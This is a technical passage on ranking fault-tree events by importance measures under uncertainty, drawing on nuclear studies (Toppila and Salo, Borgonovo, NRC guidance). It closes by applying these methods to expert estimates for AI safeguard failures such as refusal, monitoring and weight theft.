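A study by Compare and colleagues treats five importance measures as voters and the 14 components of a nuclear plant's auxiliary feed-water system as candidates. The six aggregation methods they tried produced orders that differed from the five measures' rankings on an average of 5.2 to 6.8 pairs of components. Local Kemenization turned all six into the same order, which differed on an average of 5.2 pairs. To check that order, the researchers cut each component's failure rate by up to 30% and ranked the components by the resulting gain in availability, which gave the same order.

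The match is weak evidence for voting, because two of the five measures had already given that order. Combining different measures is also questionable, since FV and RAW have different uses and a compromise between them may suit neither use. Voting suits the draws of a sampling run better, since every draw ranks the events by the same measure and the input distributions determine how many votes each order gets. Compare and colleagues left applying voting to uncertain failure probabilities for future work.

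An extension of the Condorcet criterion places a whole set of events above the rest if every event in the set beats every event outside it by majority. The analyst can then report the cycle of X, Y and Z as one group in the right place on a longer list, with a note that the experts' disagreement prevents any order within the group.

### Folding the uncertainty into one RAW value

Borgonovo and Smith take a different approach to the overlapping RAW ranges in their lunar mission model. They replace RAW with a version that averages over the uncertainty before taking the ratio:

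$$ERAW_i = \frac{E[T \mid i \text{ occurs}]}{E[T]}$$

The E in ERAW stands for "epistemic". Borgonovo and Smith prove that ERAW equals ordinary RAW if the probabilities have independent distributions, the point values are the means, and learning that event *i* has occurred does not change the distributions of the other events' probabilities. Under these conditions, an analyst who already uses means gains nothing by switching to ERAW.

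RAW values calculated at the median probabilities differ from ERAW values. In the misuse tree, with independent error factors of 10, ERAW is about 84 for W, 11 for R, 7 for M and 4 for G, while RAW at the medians is 500, 25, 15 and 10. The order is the same, but W's lead is smaller under ERAW because the mean risk is much higher than the risk at the medians. Most of that increase comes from the route through R and M.

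ERAW can differ from RAW calculated at mean values when events share a parameter. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and their common failure probability has a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 10. RAW at the mean is 1,000. Because the valves share the uncertain probability, the mean risk is about seven times the risk calculated at the mean probability. ERAW is therefore about 140 if the analyst sets one valve to failed and leaves the other's distribution unchanged. Borgonovo and Smith leave the distribution unchanged in their formula for identical components, and say that analysts rarely update the distributions in practice.

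Their definition, however, calls for the distribution the analyst would hold after learning of the failure. One failed valve is evidence that the design is unreliable, which makes the second failure about seven times more likely and brings ERAW back to 1,000. The higher figure applies if a valve has failed for unknown reasons, and the lower one if engineers have taken a working valve out of service. An event with an ERAW of 500 would rank below the valves in the first case and above them in the second.

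In the lunar mission model, 479 of the 872 basic events had no effect on the risk, and 51 caused a loss on their own and so shared first place. Of the other 342 events, 322 had a different rank on ERAW than on RAW once Borgonovo and Smith included shared parameters, with an average change of 13 places. Some of these changes may be due to sampling error. In a separate run with independent inputs, where the two measures should be equal, one event had a RAW of 1.0144 and an ERAW of 1.0151. A difference that small can change the order of events with values this close to 1.

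Other single-number measures use more of the distribution. *Components importance ranking considering the effect of epistemic uncertainty* (2020) ranks a component by how much the whole distribution of system reliability changes when the component's state changes. The measure can detect a change in spread even when the mean stays the same, but it still gives only one value per component and no probability that the resulting order is right.

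ERAW has the same limitation. Its averaging removes the overlap from the chart but adds no information about which event is more important. In the misuse tree, the values of 11 for R and 7 for M look clearly different, yet M ranks above R in about 40% of draws.

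## Ranking with intervals instead of distributions

Every pairwise rank probability depends on the shapes of the input distributions, and sometimes there is no good basis for choosing a shape. Suppose two failures, U and V, play the same role in a tree, so the more probable one ranks higher on FV. V has a probability of 0.02, based on long records, but the only expert on U will say only that its probability is between 0.001 and 0.1. If the analyst spreads U evenly over that range, U ranks above V with a probability of 81%. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is just as reasonable for a rare failure, gives 35%. The more likely order therefore depends on the analyst's choice of distribution, for which the expert gave no basis.

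The analyst can instead use only the bounds and check whether the order is the same everywhere within them. The order of U and V changes within the bounds because 0.02 lies inside U's range, so the analyst reports that their order is unknown.

### Where the bounds come from

*Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities* (Toppila and Salo, 2016) lists several possible sources of bounds, including confidence intervals, simulation and fuzzy probabilities. In an earlier example from Toppila and Salo, a component fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.031. Fewer trials produce a wider interval. *Yhteisviat ja intervallitodennäköisyydet vikapuuanalyysissä* (Jussila, 2013), a Finnish bachelor's thesis that extends Toppila and Salo's method, reports an interval of 0.053 to 0.174 for 10 failures in 100 trials.

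Someone still has to choose the confidence level, and the bounds may still come from a distribution. Laitonen and colleagues' software for this kind of analysis reads each event's distribution from FinPSA, a Finnish risk analysis program, and calculates bounds at the confidence level the user enters. It then does not use the probabilities of the values between the bounds.

### Interval dominance

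Toppila and Salo (2013), in *A Computational Framework for Prioritization of Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, compare events in pairs. Event *i* dominates event *j* if two conditions hold:

- *i* is at least as important as *j* for all probabilities within the bounds
- *i* is more important than *j* for some of them.

Laitonen and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which either of two failures, A or B, can cause an accident. At probabilities of 0.05 for A and 0.01 for B, A has the higher FV. If A's probability may be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 and B's from 0.005 to 0.05, A does not dominate B, because A's could be 0.01 while B's is 0.05. If better data narrowed the ranges to 0.03–0.07 for A and 0.005–0.025 for B, A would dominate, because its lowest value would be above B's highest.

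Unlike pairwise probabilities, dominance cannot form a cycle. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The analyst can draw these relations as a graph, with an arrow from each event to those it dominates. The graph also shows the limits on each event's rank. For example, an event that five others dominate can rank no higher than sixth.

Dominance cannot contradict the point ranking either, as long as the point values lie within the bounds. They usually do, even when they are means, because the mean of a lognormal distribution stays below the 95th percentile until the error factor exceeds about 220. Jussila notes that intervals either preserve an order or leave it open, but never reverse it. An interval analysis will therefore not find rank reversals and can only leave the affected pairs without an arrow.

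A missing arrow between two events can mean either that they always tie or that their order is unknown. In the misuse tree, R and M always tie on FV, so neither dominates the other and the graph has no arrow between them. As with pairwise probabilities, the analyst should mark permanent ties separately.

### Checking an order without trying every value

The bounds allow infinitely many sets of probabilities, but the analyst needs to check only a finite number. The analyst first subtracts one importance value from the other and simplifies, as in the earlier comparison of R and W. If the basic events are independent, the result is a multilinear function, meaning it is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed.

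A straight line over an interval is lowest at one of the two ends, so the analyst can start from any set of values and move each probability in turn to one end of its range without increasing the function. The function therefore reaches its lowest value at a corner of the box that the bounds form, where every probability is at its lower or upper bound. If the function is not negative at any corner, it is not negative anywhere in the box.

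With *n* uncertain probabilities there are $2^n$ corners, which is 128 for seven events and more than two billion for 31. The algorithm that Toppila and Salo developed avoids most of them by alternating two steps:

1. **Bounding.** Calculate a value that the function cannot fall below. If it is zero or more, the first event is never less important. A second quick calculation can show that the function must be negative somewhere, in which case there is no dominance.
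2. **Branching.** If neither calculation settles the matter, pick one probability, set it to its lower bound and then to its upper bound, and repeat the first step for each of the two simpler functions.

Each branching step removes one variable, so the procedure always ends.

Their system of seven components shows both steps. The order of components 1 and 5 on FV depends on the sign of the difference derived earlier:

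$$g = p_1p_3p_7 + p_1p_4p_7 - p_2p_3p_5p_6 - p_2p_4p_5p_6$$

Suppose every probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03. For the quick lower limit, the analyst puts 0.01 into the positive terms and 0.03 into the negative ones. The positive terms add up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the negative terms subtract 1.62 × 10⁻⁶, so the lower limit is positive. Component 1 therefore dominates component 5, and the algorithm does not need to evaluate any corners.

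If the upper bound is 0.04, the negative terms add up to 0.00000512 and the quick limit falls below zero. This does not disprove dominance, because the calculation sets $p_3$ and $p_4$ to 0.01 in the positive terms and to 0.04 in the negative ones, and each probability can have only one value at a time. Branching on these two probabilities gives four cases. The lower limit is positive in all of them, and the smallest is 0.00000072, when both probabilities are 0.01. Component 1 therefore still dominates component 5.

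### How wide the bounds can be

When all seven components have a probability of 0.02, component 7 has the highest FV at 0.98, followed by components 1 to 4 at 0.5 and components 5 and 6 at 0.02. This gives 14 strictly ordered pairs. The table, calculated from the minimal cut sets, shows which of these pairs are still dominances when every component's probability has the same bounds.

| Bounds | Remaining FV dominances |
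|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 7 over all others; 1–4 over 5 and 6 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | The same |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 7 over 5 and 6 only |
| 0.01 to above 0.1 | None |

The four-way tie disappears as soon as the probabilities can differ, and components 1 to 4 become incomparable with each other.

Toppila and Salo state in their slides that no component dominates another at bounds of 0.01 to 0.04. That does not follow from the cut sets they list, because components 1 and 5 keep their order until the upper bound reaches about 0.046. Stopping the calculation at the quick lower limit would give all 14 dominances at 0.03 and none at 0.04, which may explain their statement.

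Birnbaum importance gives a different result for the same bounds. Component 7 has about twice the Birnbaum importance of components 1 to 4 at the point values, but it no longer dominates them when the probabilities can range from 0.01 to 0.03. It ranks above component 1 only if $p_1 + p_2$ is larger than $p_7 + p_5p_6$, and the first sum can be as low as 0.02 while the second is as high as 0.031.

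### The misuse tree with bounds

For the misuse tree, suppose each probability's lower and upper bounds are its median divided by and multiplied by its error factor. R ranks above W on FV when R × M is greater than W, and at the medians R × M is three times W. In the worst case for R, R and M are at their lower bounds and W is at its upper bound, so R dominates W only if the product of the three error factors is below 3. If the three factors are equal, each must be below about 1.44, so the developer would have to know each probability to within about 44%.

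| Order in the point ranking | Largest common error factor at which it is a dominance | Pairwise probability at an error factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| G above R, M and W on FV | Any | 100% |
| R and M above W on FV | 1.44 | 67% |
| W above R and M on RAW | Any | 100% |
| W above G on RAW | 3.9 | 95% |
| R above M on RAW | 1.29 | 60% |

Only the structural rankings hold for all interval bounds. For example, W has a higher RAW than R and M however little the developer knows about the security of the weights.

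Dominance is a very strict test for the other pairs. With independent lognormal inputs and an error factor of 2, R ranks above W on FV with a probability of 93%, but the interval method leaves the pair incomparable. Dominance begins only when the error factor falls to 1.44, where the probability is 99.8%. The order then reverses only if at least one input lies outside its 90% bounds.

The result also depends on the confidence level. If the error factors are 3, R dominates W with 40% intervals but not with 90% intervals. An analyst who reports dominances should therefore always give the level. Repeating the calculation at two or three levels helps show the level at which each order is lost.

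Bounds that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. Suppose an expert gives an error factor of 1.4 for every input, so that R dominates W, but is as overconfident as the people whose 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time. The error factors should then be about 2.3, and the probability that R ranks above W is about 90%, which makes the order fairly safe but less certain than the arrow on the graph suggests.

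### The residual heat removal system

Toppila and Salo applied the method to the system that removes the heat a reactor continues to produce after shutdown. VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, supplied the data. The fault tree has 31 basic events and 147 minimal cut sets of one to three events each. A component typically appears in one to 13 of the cut sets. They used 90% confidence intervals for the bounds.

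They found relatively few FV dominances and concluded that uncertainty strongly affected the priorities. The event ranked 5th at point values had an FV of 0.0586, about eleven times the 0.00521 of the event ranked 12th, yet neither dominated the other.

With an elevenfold gap, the order can be very likely even without dominance. If the comparison involved only two single probabilities, dominance would require the ratio of their medians to exceed the square of the error factor. With a ratio of 11.2, an error factor of 3.5 is enough to prevent it. For independent lognormal inputs, the higher-ranked event would still be more important in about 99% of draws, or 89% with error factors of 10. The actual comparison may involve more probabilities, so these percentages only illustrate how likely an order can be when the arrow is missing. Sampling the same model would show which incomparable pairs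 have a nearly certain order and which are close to even.

Using 90% intervals for the inputs also does not make the dominances 90% certain. If the intervals were independent and each had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 31 did would be only 4%. For a 90% chance that all 31 were right, each would have to be a 99.7% interval. In practice, a single value outside its bounds rarely overturns a dominance, because the other probabilities would usually also have to be unfavourable.

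The computation is manageable. The 2013 article by Toppila and Salo reports that a tailored algorithm solved the case in seconds. Laitonen and colleagues, who were students at Aalto University, programmed the same method in MATLAB. Their version took 4.27 hours, which they judged too slow for practical use. It tested the sign of a function more than five million times, or about 11,000 times for each of the 465 pairs, while each pair can have up to two billion corners.

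Toppila and Salo describe the results as "transparent, conservative and justifiable". The method uses cut sets and confidence intervals that a standard fault tree analysis already provides, and a reader can check an arrow by finding the least favourable corner. It is conservative because it ranks one event above another only when that order holds for all values within the bounds. This is a drawback for someone who must choose between the 5th and 12th events, because the graph does not rank the 5th above the 12th.

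### Identical components

The method lets each probability vary freely within its own bounds, which ignores state-of-knowledge correlation. Laitonen and colleagues object that the probabilities of identical components should vary together.

The seven-component system shows how much this can matter. If all seven components are identical and have the same unknown failure probability *p*, the FVs are

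$$FV_7 = \frac{1}{1+p} \qquad FV_{1\text{–}4} = \frac{1}{2} \qquad FV_{5,6} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The order is then the same for every *p* between 0 and 1, and components 1 to 4 always tie. Letting the seven probabilities vary separately between 0.01 and 0.05 removes 12 of the 14 dominances. Nearly all of the apparent instability therefore comes from combinations that give identical components different probabilities.

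Treating the probabilities as unrelated can make a stable order look unstable, but not the reverse. The box includes the cases in which all components have equal probabilities, so an order that holds throughout the box also holds in those cases. In sampling, however, independent draws can make an order look either more or less certain than it is.

Merging variables is not enough to correct the method. When several events share *p*, the difference contains powers such as $p^2 - p^3$ and is no longer linear in *p*, so its lowest value may occur between the bounds. Laitonen and colleagues left correlations for future development, and Chang, Zhou and colleagues address dependence between the events in *How dependent basic events with interval-valued probabilities affect fault tree analysis*.

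Dependence between the failures themselves has a different effect, because it changes the probabilities of the cut sets. Jussila adds common-cause failures to the same system, using a model in which a share $\beta$ of a component's failures comes from a cause that disables its whole group, such as a fire in a room that contains all the pumps. If components 5 and 6 form a group, both fail with a probability of about $\beta p$ instead of $p^2$. With $p = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the double failure 50 times as likely and raises the FV of component 5 from 0.002 to 0.09.

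The point ranking stays the same, but most of the dominances disappear. With β between 0.05 and 0.15 and all component probabilities between 0.001 and 0.003, Jussila finds that the only dominances left are those of component 7 over 5 and 6. At these component bounds, all 14 would hold if there were no common cause or if the upper bound of β were below 1/9, and none would hold if it were above 1/3. An analyst who leaves a common cause out of the tree can therefore report orders as stable when they are not, however wide the bounds on the component probabilities are.

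### Possibility theory

An expert can often say which values are more plausible without being able to give their probabilities. Possibility theory uses this information, which a pair of bounds leaves out. A possibility distribution gives each value a level from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully plausible). Cutting the distribution at any level gives an interval, which narrows as the level rises.

For the misuse tree, suppose the medians are the most plausible values and the expert rules out anything more than a factor of ten away. On a logarithmic scale, the level falls in a straight line from 1 at the median to 0 at the limits. R and W can then be compared on FV by repeating the interval test at every level. Below a level of 0.84, the intervals are too wide for either to dominate, but from 0.84 up, the error factors are less than 1.44 and R dominates W.

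The possibility that W ranks above R is therefore 0.84, and the possibility that R ranks above W is 1. The theory defines the necessity of a statement as one minus the possibility of its opposite, so the necessity that R ranks above W is 0.16. For a single uncertain quantity, necessity and possibility can serve as lower and upper limits on a probability. Here they would put the probability that R ranks above W between 16% and 100%, a range that contains the 67% from the lognormal calculation but is much less informative. With several inputs these limits are only approximate, because the calculation uses the same level for all inputs and does not cover every way the inputs could be related.

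In *Component Ranking by Birnbaum Importance in Presence of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Baraldi, Compare and Zio (2013) use possibility theory to account for uncertain failure probabilities when ranking components by Birnbaum importance. Their example is a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system. They warn that ignoring the uncertainty can lead to a ranking that is wrong and not conservative. In the misuse tree, W would rank above R on Birnbaum importance with a necessity of 1, since within the expert's limits monitoring never misses more than half of the attempts. R would rank above M with a necessity of only 0.11.

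Analysts can use possibility distributions for some inputs and probability distributions for others. *Uncertainty propagation and importance measure assessment*, which also covers the feedwater system, uses probability distributions where there are enough data for statistical analysis and possibility distributions where experts have given imprecise statements. A developer could likewise set a probability distribution for R from test results and use an expert's limits for W.

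Some methods accept imprecise inputs but return a single ranking. *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing* (2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which resemble possibility distributions, to study contamination of a chemical cargo and loss of steering on a ship. It weights the experts by several criteria and ranks the basic events by criticality. A single ranking is easy to use, but it does not show which events would change places at other values the experts considered plausible.

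### Belief functions

Belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, let the analyst assign weights to several ranges. The belief in a statement is the total weight of the ranges in which it must be true, and its plausibility is the total weight of the ranges in which it could be true.

Suppose three experts give ranges for R, M and W, and the analyst weights them by their results on calibration questions. Multiplying the bounds for R and M gives these invented ranges:

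| Expert | Weight | R × M | W | Higher on FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.0008–0.0024 | 0.0002–0.0006 | R |
| Second | 30% | 0.0002–0.01 | 0.0001–0.002 | Either |
| Third | 20% | 0.00005–0.0002 | 0.0005–0.001 | W |

The belief that R ranks above W is 0.5, which is the first expert's weight. The plausibility is 0.8 because the second expert, whose weight is 0.3, gives ranges that allow either order. The remaining 0.2 is the weight of the expert who is sure of the opposite. A single pairwise probability would not distinguish the undecided expert from the opposing one. To calculate it, the analyst would have to assume a distribution within the second expert's ranges, and the result could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

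Toppila and Salo cite Sallak and colleagues (2013) among the researchers who have applied this theory or related methods to reliability. Curcurù, Galante and La Fata (2016), in *A Dempster-Shafer Theory-Based Approach to Compute the Birnbaum Importance Measure*, use failure data that experts give as intervals to calculate an interval for each component's Birnbaum importance. These intervals can overlap even when the order is certain, as the ranges for W and R do, so they do not provide a ranking directly. Curcurù and colleagues rank the components with plausibility curves instead. If an analyst builds these curves separately for each component, they lose the link between components that depend on the same inputs, just as separate importance distributions do. Comparing R × M with W inside each expert's ranges, as in the table, keeps that link.

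## How far rankings moved in nuclear studies

In Toppila and Salo's heat removal case, few FV orders held everywhere within the bounds, but an interval analysis cannot show how often the other orders would change. Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* gives these frequencies for part of another nuclear plant, the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

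### The reactor model

Borgonovo took one accident sequence from a 1991 risk assessment of this research reactor. It begins with a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which cooling water escapes through a major break. Core damage follows if either of two safety systems fails: the scram system, which shuts the reactor down, or the firewater injection system, which supplies water.

The research-reactor model mentioned earlier has 44 basic events, 289 minimal cut sets and 31 parameters, which vary independently and all have an error factor of 10. Borgonovo compared the ranking in each of 4,096 quasi-random samples with the point ranking. He treats the case as an exercise and draws no conclusions about how the plant should be run, because the same basic events also appear in other accident sequences at the reactor.

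### RAW: certain at both ends

Borgonovo lists eleven events that tied for first place on RAW in the point ranking and kept first place in every sample. The lowest-ranked events never rose above any others. The order changed only in the middle of the list, where, for example, events 16 to 20 had about a 30% chance of ranking above events 6 to 9.

Part of this stability comes from the structure of the tree. Events under the same OR gate have equal RAW whatever their probabilities, so the eleven top-ranked events could not overtake each other. If each of them is enough to cause core damage once the coolant is escaping, its RAW is the highest any event can have. In that case, no other event could have overtaken them even with error factors of 100, and the certainty of their first place is not evidence about the quality of the data.

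The 30% figure covers 20 pairs of events, but these are not 20 separate findings because events 6 to 9 always have the same RAW.

### FV: close contests at the top

No event's rank by Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance was certain. Event 22 ranked first on point estimates, but each of six other events had at least a 28% chance of ranking above it. Event 11 ranked above it in 46% of samples, so event 22 ranked first in at most 54%.

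Five of the six rivals have the same RAW as event 22. Borgonovo attributes these ties to OR gates. When two events are behind the same OR gate, the one with the higher probability also has the higher FV, so each comparison involves only two uncertain probabilities. Applying the earlier lognormal formula in reverse gives the distance between those two probabilities. The last two columns of the table come from that formula, not from Borgonovo.

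| Rival of event 22 | Point rank on FV | Ranks above event 22 (EF 10) | Event 22's point FV divided by the rival's | Would rank above event 22 at EF 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 11 | 2 or 3 | 46% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Event 12 | 5 | 44% | 1.3 | 38% |
| Event 5 | 6 | 33% | 2.4 | 18% |
| Event 39 | 7 | 30% | 2.8 | 14% |
| Event 4 | 10 | 28% | 3.2 | 11% |
| Event 30 | 4 | 29% | – | – |

(Event 11 has two possible ranks because Borgonovo calls it third in one sentence and second in another.)

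The top of the FV ranking is uncertain mainly because the leading events have similar FV values. Better data would separate event 22 from event 4 fairly quickly but would hardly separate it from event 11. At an error factor of 2.2, about that of the explosive valves, event 11 would still rank above event 22 in about 38% of samples, and event 4 would rank above event 22 in about 4%. For 90% confidence in the order of events 22 and 11, both would need an error factor of about 1.2. The emergency diesel generators in the NRC lecture reach that precision, but only with 214 recorded failures.

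Event 30 ranks fourth at point values, yet it overtakes event 22 less often than the events ranked fifth, sixth and seventh do. This may be because its cut sets contain an additional uncertain failure. Suppose event 22's point FV is 1.3 times event 30's, which would fit their ranks. The point values are means, and with an error factor of 10, each mean is 2.7 times its median. The additional failure would therefore raise the ratio of the medians from 1.3 to about 3.5. Event 30 would then rank above event 22 in about 30% of samples, close to the reported 29%.

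Further down the list, events could move many places. Event 30 had a 43% chance of falling below event 37, which ranks 14th, and a 29% chance of falling below event 38, which ranks 17th. Event 12, in fifth place, had about a 30% chance of falling below each of the events ranked 12th and 14th. Borgonovo found that uncertainty had a particularly strong effect from the seventh or eighth place down. Event 29, which ranks eighth, had 17 comparisons with probabilities between 25% and 75%, the range he shades as uncertain. Even events 31 and 32, tied at 21st, had a 28% chance of overtaking it.

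### One reported reversal

Borgonovo describes only one rank reversal, between event 29 and event 17, which ranks 11th. The point ranking places event 29 above event 17, but event 29 ranked higher in only 49% of samples.

Even this reversal is doubtful, both because of sampling error and because Borgonovo interprets his matrix entries inconsistently. He defines an entry as the probability that the first event is more important than the second, and he interprets the 0.49 this way. But he interprets the 0.28 for event 29 against events 31 and 32 as the probability that event 29 is less important. If the 0.49 also had that meaning, event 29 would rank above event 17 in 51% of samples and there would be no reversal. Under either interpretation, the inputs give almost no indication of whether event 17 or event 29 is more important.

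The other orders may be unreliable even though only one reversed. An order that holds in 54% of samples does not count as a reversal, but that is only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Using the same error factor throughout also makes reversals less likely. When two cut sets have the same number of independent lognormal factors, all with an error factor of 10, the one with the larger product of means also has the larger product of medians, so it ranks higher in most samples. A reversal requires the cut sets to differ in some other way, such as an additional factor in one of them or different error factors, as in the earlier comparison of a well-tested failure with a poorly understood one. A reactor model with error factors of 3 for well-tested pumps and 30 for rare human errors could have many more reversals than this one, even if its inputs were more precise on average.

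### How often events changed class

Plant operators often use importance measures to sort components into classes. Borgonovo used thresholds of 10 for RAW and 0.05 for FV, which give four classes.

| Class | RAW above 10 | FV above 0.05 | Significance | Events at point values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | Very high | 8 |
| II | Yes | No | High | 6 |
| III | No | Yes | High | 4 |
| IV | No | No | Low | 27 |

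Only four events, numbers 41 to 44, stayed in the same class in every sample. Most of the others were usually in their point-value class, but Borgonovo lists eight that were more often in a different one. In each case, the more probable class was less significant than the point-value class. These are some of the class probabilities he reports:

| Event | Class at point values | Class probabilities |
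|---|---|---|
| 1 | IV | IV 89%, III 11% |
| 6 | IV | IV 72%, II 26%, I 2% |
| 12 | I | I 51%, II 49% |
| 5 | I | II 54% |
| 4 | I | II 65% |
| 23 | I | II 73% |

Events 4, 5 and 12 are certain to tie for first place on RAW, and their class is uncertain only because of FV. An event that moves from class I to class II is still in a high-significance class, so these three changes may have little practical effect.

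The counts in the 2008 preprint are not quite consistent. The four classes contain 45 events, but the model has only 44. Event 23 ranks 14th on FV with a value of 0.062, so at least 14 events should be above the threshold of 0.05, but classes I and III together contain only 12. The stability counts also add up to 45: four events never changed class, 33 usually stayed and eight usually moved. The last number may really be seven. Borgonovo lists event 19 among the eight but later states that every method puts it in class IV, and an event in the lowest class cannot move to a lower one.

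### Why the most probable class was lower

Event 23 has a point FV of 0.062, above the 0.05 threshold, but its FV was below 0.05 in 73% of samples. Its RAW was below 10 in only 0.5% of samples.

This is again because a wide lognormal distribution has a median well below its mean. Suppose event 23's contribution to the risk is lognormal with an error factor of 10, while the rest of the risk stays at its mean. The event's FV is then below 0.05 whenever its contribution is less than 80% of its mean, which happens in 70% of draws, close to the reported 73%.

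In the remaining draws, the FV can be far above 0.05, which keeps the average high. When Borgonovo classified the events by mean FV and mean RAW instead of point values, only events 16 and 17 changed class. The classes may still be uncertain despite this agreement, because rare, large values raise both the point values and the averages.

More precise inputs may not make the class of an event this close to the threshold clear. In the same calculation, an error factor of 3 puts event 23 below 0.05 in 50% of draws, so its class is as uncertain as possible. Even with an error factor of about 1.5, the event is above the threshold in just under 80% of draws.

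A different threshold would have a larger effect. Borgonovo cites thresholds of 2 for RAW and 0.01 for FV in a 1999 article on practice at Duke Power Company. With an FV threshold of 0.01, event 23 would be below the threshold in only about 26% of draws at an error factor of 10. Other events, with FVs close to 0.01, would have uncertain classes instead.

### Identical pumps

A class can also mislead when a change affects several components at once. The firewater system's three pumps share two parameters, one for failure to start and one for failure while running. For the first pump, these failures are events 18 and 19, both in class IV.

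To assess the two failures of a single pump (events 18 and 19) together, Borgonovo uses the differential importance measure (DIM), the share of a small change in total risk that comes from one input when all inputs change by the same proportion. The DIMs of separate inputs can be added, unlike their FV or RAW values. Events 18 and 19 have a DIM of 0.0042 each, or 0.0084 together. This is well below one benchmark he suggests, the value of about 0.023 that each event would have if all 44 contributed equally.

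Changing the quality requirements for buying all three pumps affects the two shared parameters. Their combined FV is 0.070 and their combined DIM is 0.031, nearly four times the DIM of the first pump's two failures. Borgonovo's diagram of the parameter classes uses a threshold of 0.008 for both measures, which puts the pair clearly in the highest class. If the threshold were instead the equal-contribution benchmark, 0.032 for 31 parameters, the pair's DIM would fall just below it.

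Uncertainty also moved the parameters' classes in the opposite direction from those of the basic events. Seven parameters were most often in class I although their point values put them in lower classes, so point values do not always overstate significance. The order of the parameters resembled the FV order of the events, in that the top seven were fairly reliable and nearly even comparisons became more common below them.

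### What the US regulator asks for

Importance classes matter because plant operators may ask to relax testing or quality requirements for components of low significance. NRC asked operators in Regulatory Guide 1.174 to make sure that data uncertainties do not affect these classes. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of the guide, keeps this request almost word for word. The guide describes an acceptable approach but is not binding, so operators can use other methods if they justify them.

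The request does not specify an error factor, a number of samples or an acceptable probability of a change in class. It would be very hard to meet if taken literally, because 40 of the 44 events in the Advanced Test Reactor model changed class in at least some samples.

A less literal interpretation would focus on harmful mistakes, since relaxing the requirements for a significant event is worse than keeping them for an insignificant one. The eight events whose most probable class was lower than their point-value class would then be of little concern, because an operator using the point values would treat them cautiously. Event 6 matters more because it is in the lowest class at point values but has a 28% chance of belonging in a higher one.

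The thresholds also need justification. NRC notes that an industry guide suggested an FV of 0.005 for individual components and 0.05 for whole systems. Borgonovo applied 0.05 to basic events. NRC considers that the criteria should depend on the plant's total risk. An FV of 0.005 corresponds to a core damage frequency of 5 in 10 million per year at a plant whose total is 1 in 10,000, but only a tenth of that at a plant whose total is 1 in 100,000.

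According to NRC, the most important influences on a risk ranking include modelling assumptions as well as data. The guide asks operators to check several that a sampling run would normally leave fixed:

- **Common-cause failures.** A component may rank high mainly because the model includes a cause that disables it together with others, or low because the model has no such cause.
- **Recovery actions.** If the analyst assumes that operators will almost always correct a failure, the components involved appear unimportant. Removing all recovery actions from the model shows how much the classes depend on this assumption.
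- **Discarded cut sets.** The cut-off for small cut sets should be low enough that those remaining account for at least 95% of the core damage frequency.
- **Groups of components.** Every part of a system may have low importance although the system as a whole has high importance, as with the three pumps.

The NRC considers it most appropriate to recalculate the total risk with the proposed change in place. It accepts importance measures as an alternative when the operator cannot estimate how the change would affect each component's reliability. To recalculate the risk for the pumps, the operator would estimate how much more often they would fail under the new purchasing rules and then calculate the core damage frequency again. The uncertainty in that result would still matter, but the operator would not have to classify the pumps first.

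### Evidence from industry

Routine industry calculations offer little evidence on how stable rankings are. According to EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), most programs could by then calculate the uncertainty in the total risk, but importance measures still generally came from point estimates.

EPRI had studied the problem in an earlier report, *Parametric Uncertainty Impacts on Option 2 Safety Significant Categorization*. Option 2 was the NRC programme that led to its rule on adjusting requirements to the safety significance of components. The 2008 guidance cites the study where it discusses point estimates, but does not give its results or error factors there. The citation shows that industry had examined the question, but not that the classes were stable.

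Cheok, Parry and Sherry, whom Borgonovo quotes, had already warned in 1998 that broad uncertainty distributions can make it difficult to rank events by importance. They also pointed out that uncertainties in different basic events may be correlated. Borgonovo concluded that his results confirmed the need to consider uncertainty when making decisions, and recommended showing point-value classes, mean-value classes and class probabilities side by side.

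The Advanced Test Reactor results probably overstate how much rankings move for equipment with long operating records, since the data for the valves or diesel generators would support an error factor much smaller than 10. They may understate it for rare human errors and other inputs that depend mostly on judgement. A more realistic test would give each event an error factor based on its own data and report how the pairwise probabilities changed.

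Recent nuclear work on uncertainty often has a different aim. In slides for a March 2026 workshop, EPRI says the key purpose of treating uncertainties is to identify the important sources and make sure analysts address them. Narukawa, Guichard and Takata discuss uncertainty importance measures in their slides for the PSAM18 risk conference. These measures show how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in the total risk.

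An input can be important in that sense without affecting the ranking, as with supplier screening in the FV comparison of R and W.

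## Whether expert estimates give a stable order of AI safeguards

Nuclear analysts can take at least some failure probabilities from operating records. AI safeguards are newer and change with each model release, so most AI risk models rely on expert estimates. These estimates rank safeguards more reliably when the differences between them are large compared with the experts' uncertainty about each safeguard.

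### What AI risk models ask for

In the least demanding approach, assessors choose bands instead of precise probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, provide a workbook for placing the likelihood and severity of each risk in coarse bands, such as one per order of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They argue that precise probabilities require historical data that novel AI risks lack.

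Bands have the same limitations as intervals. In the misuse tree, R (model refusal fails) and M (monitoring fails) would both be in the band from 0.01 to 0.1, and W (weights stolen) in the band from 0.0001 to 0.001. R × M could then be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01, which includes W's whole band, so the bands do not determine whether R or W ranks higher by FV. If each value were spread evenly over its band on a logarithmic scale, the probability that R ranks above W would be 83%.

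Assessors can also choose the wrong band. Suppose two failures play the same role in a tree and an assessor puts them in neighbouring bands. If each assigned band has a 25% chance of being one too high and a 25% chance of being one too low, the failure in the higher band is more probable only about 81% of the time.

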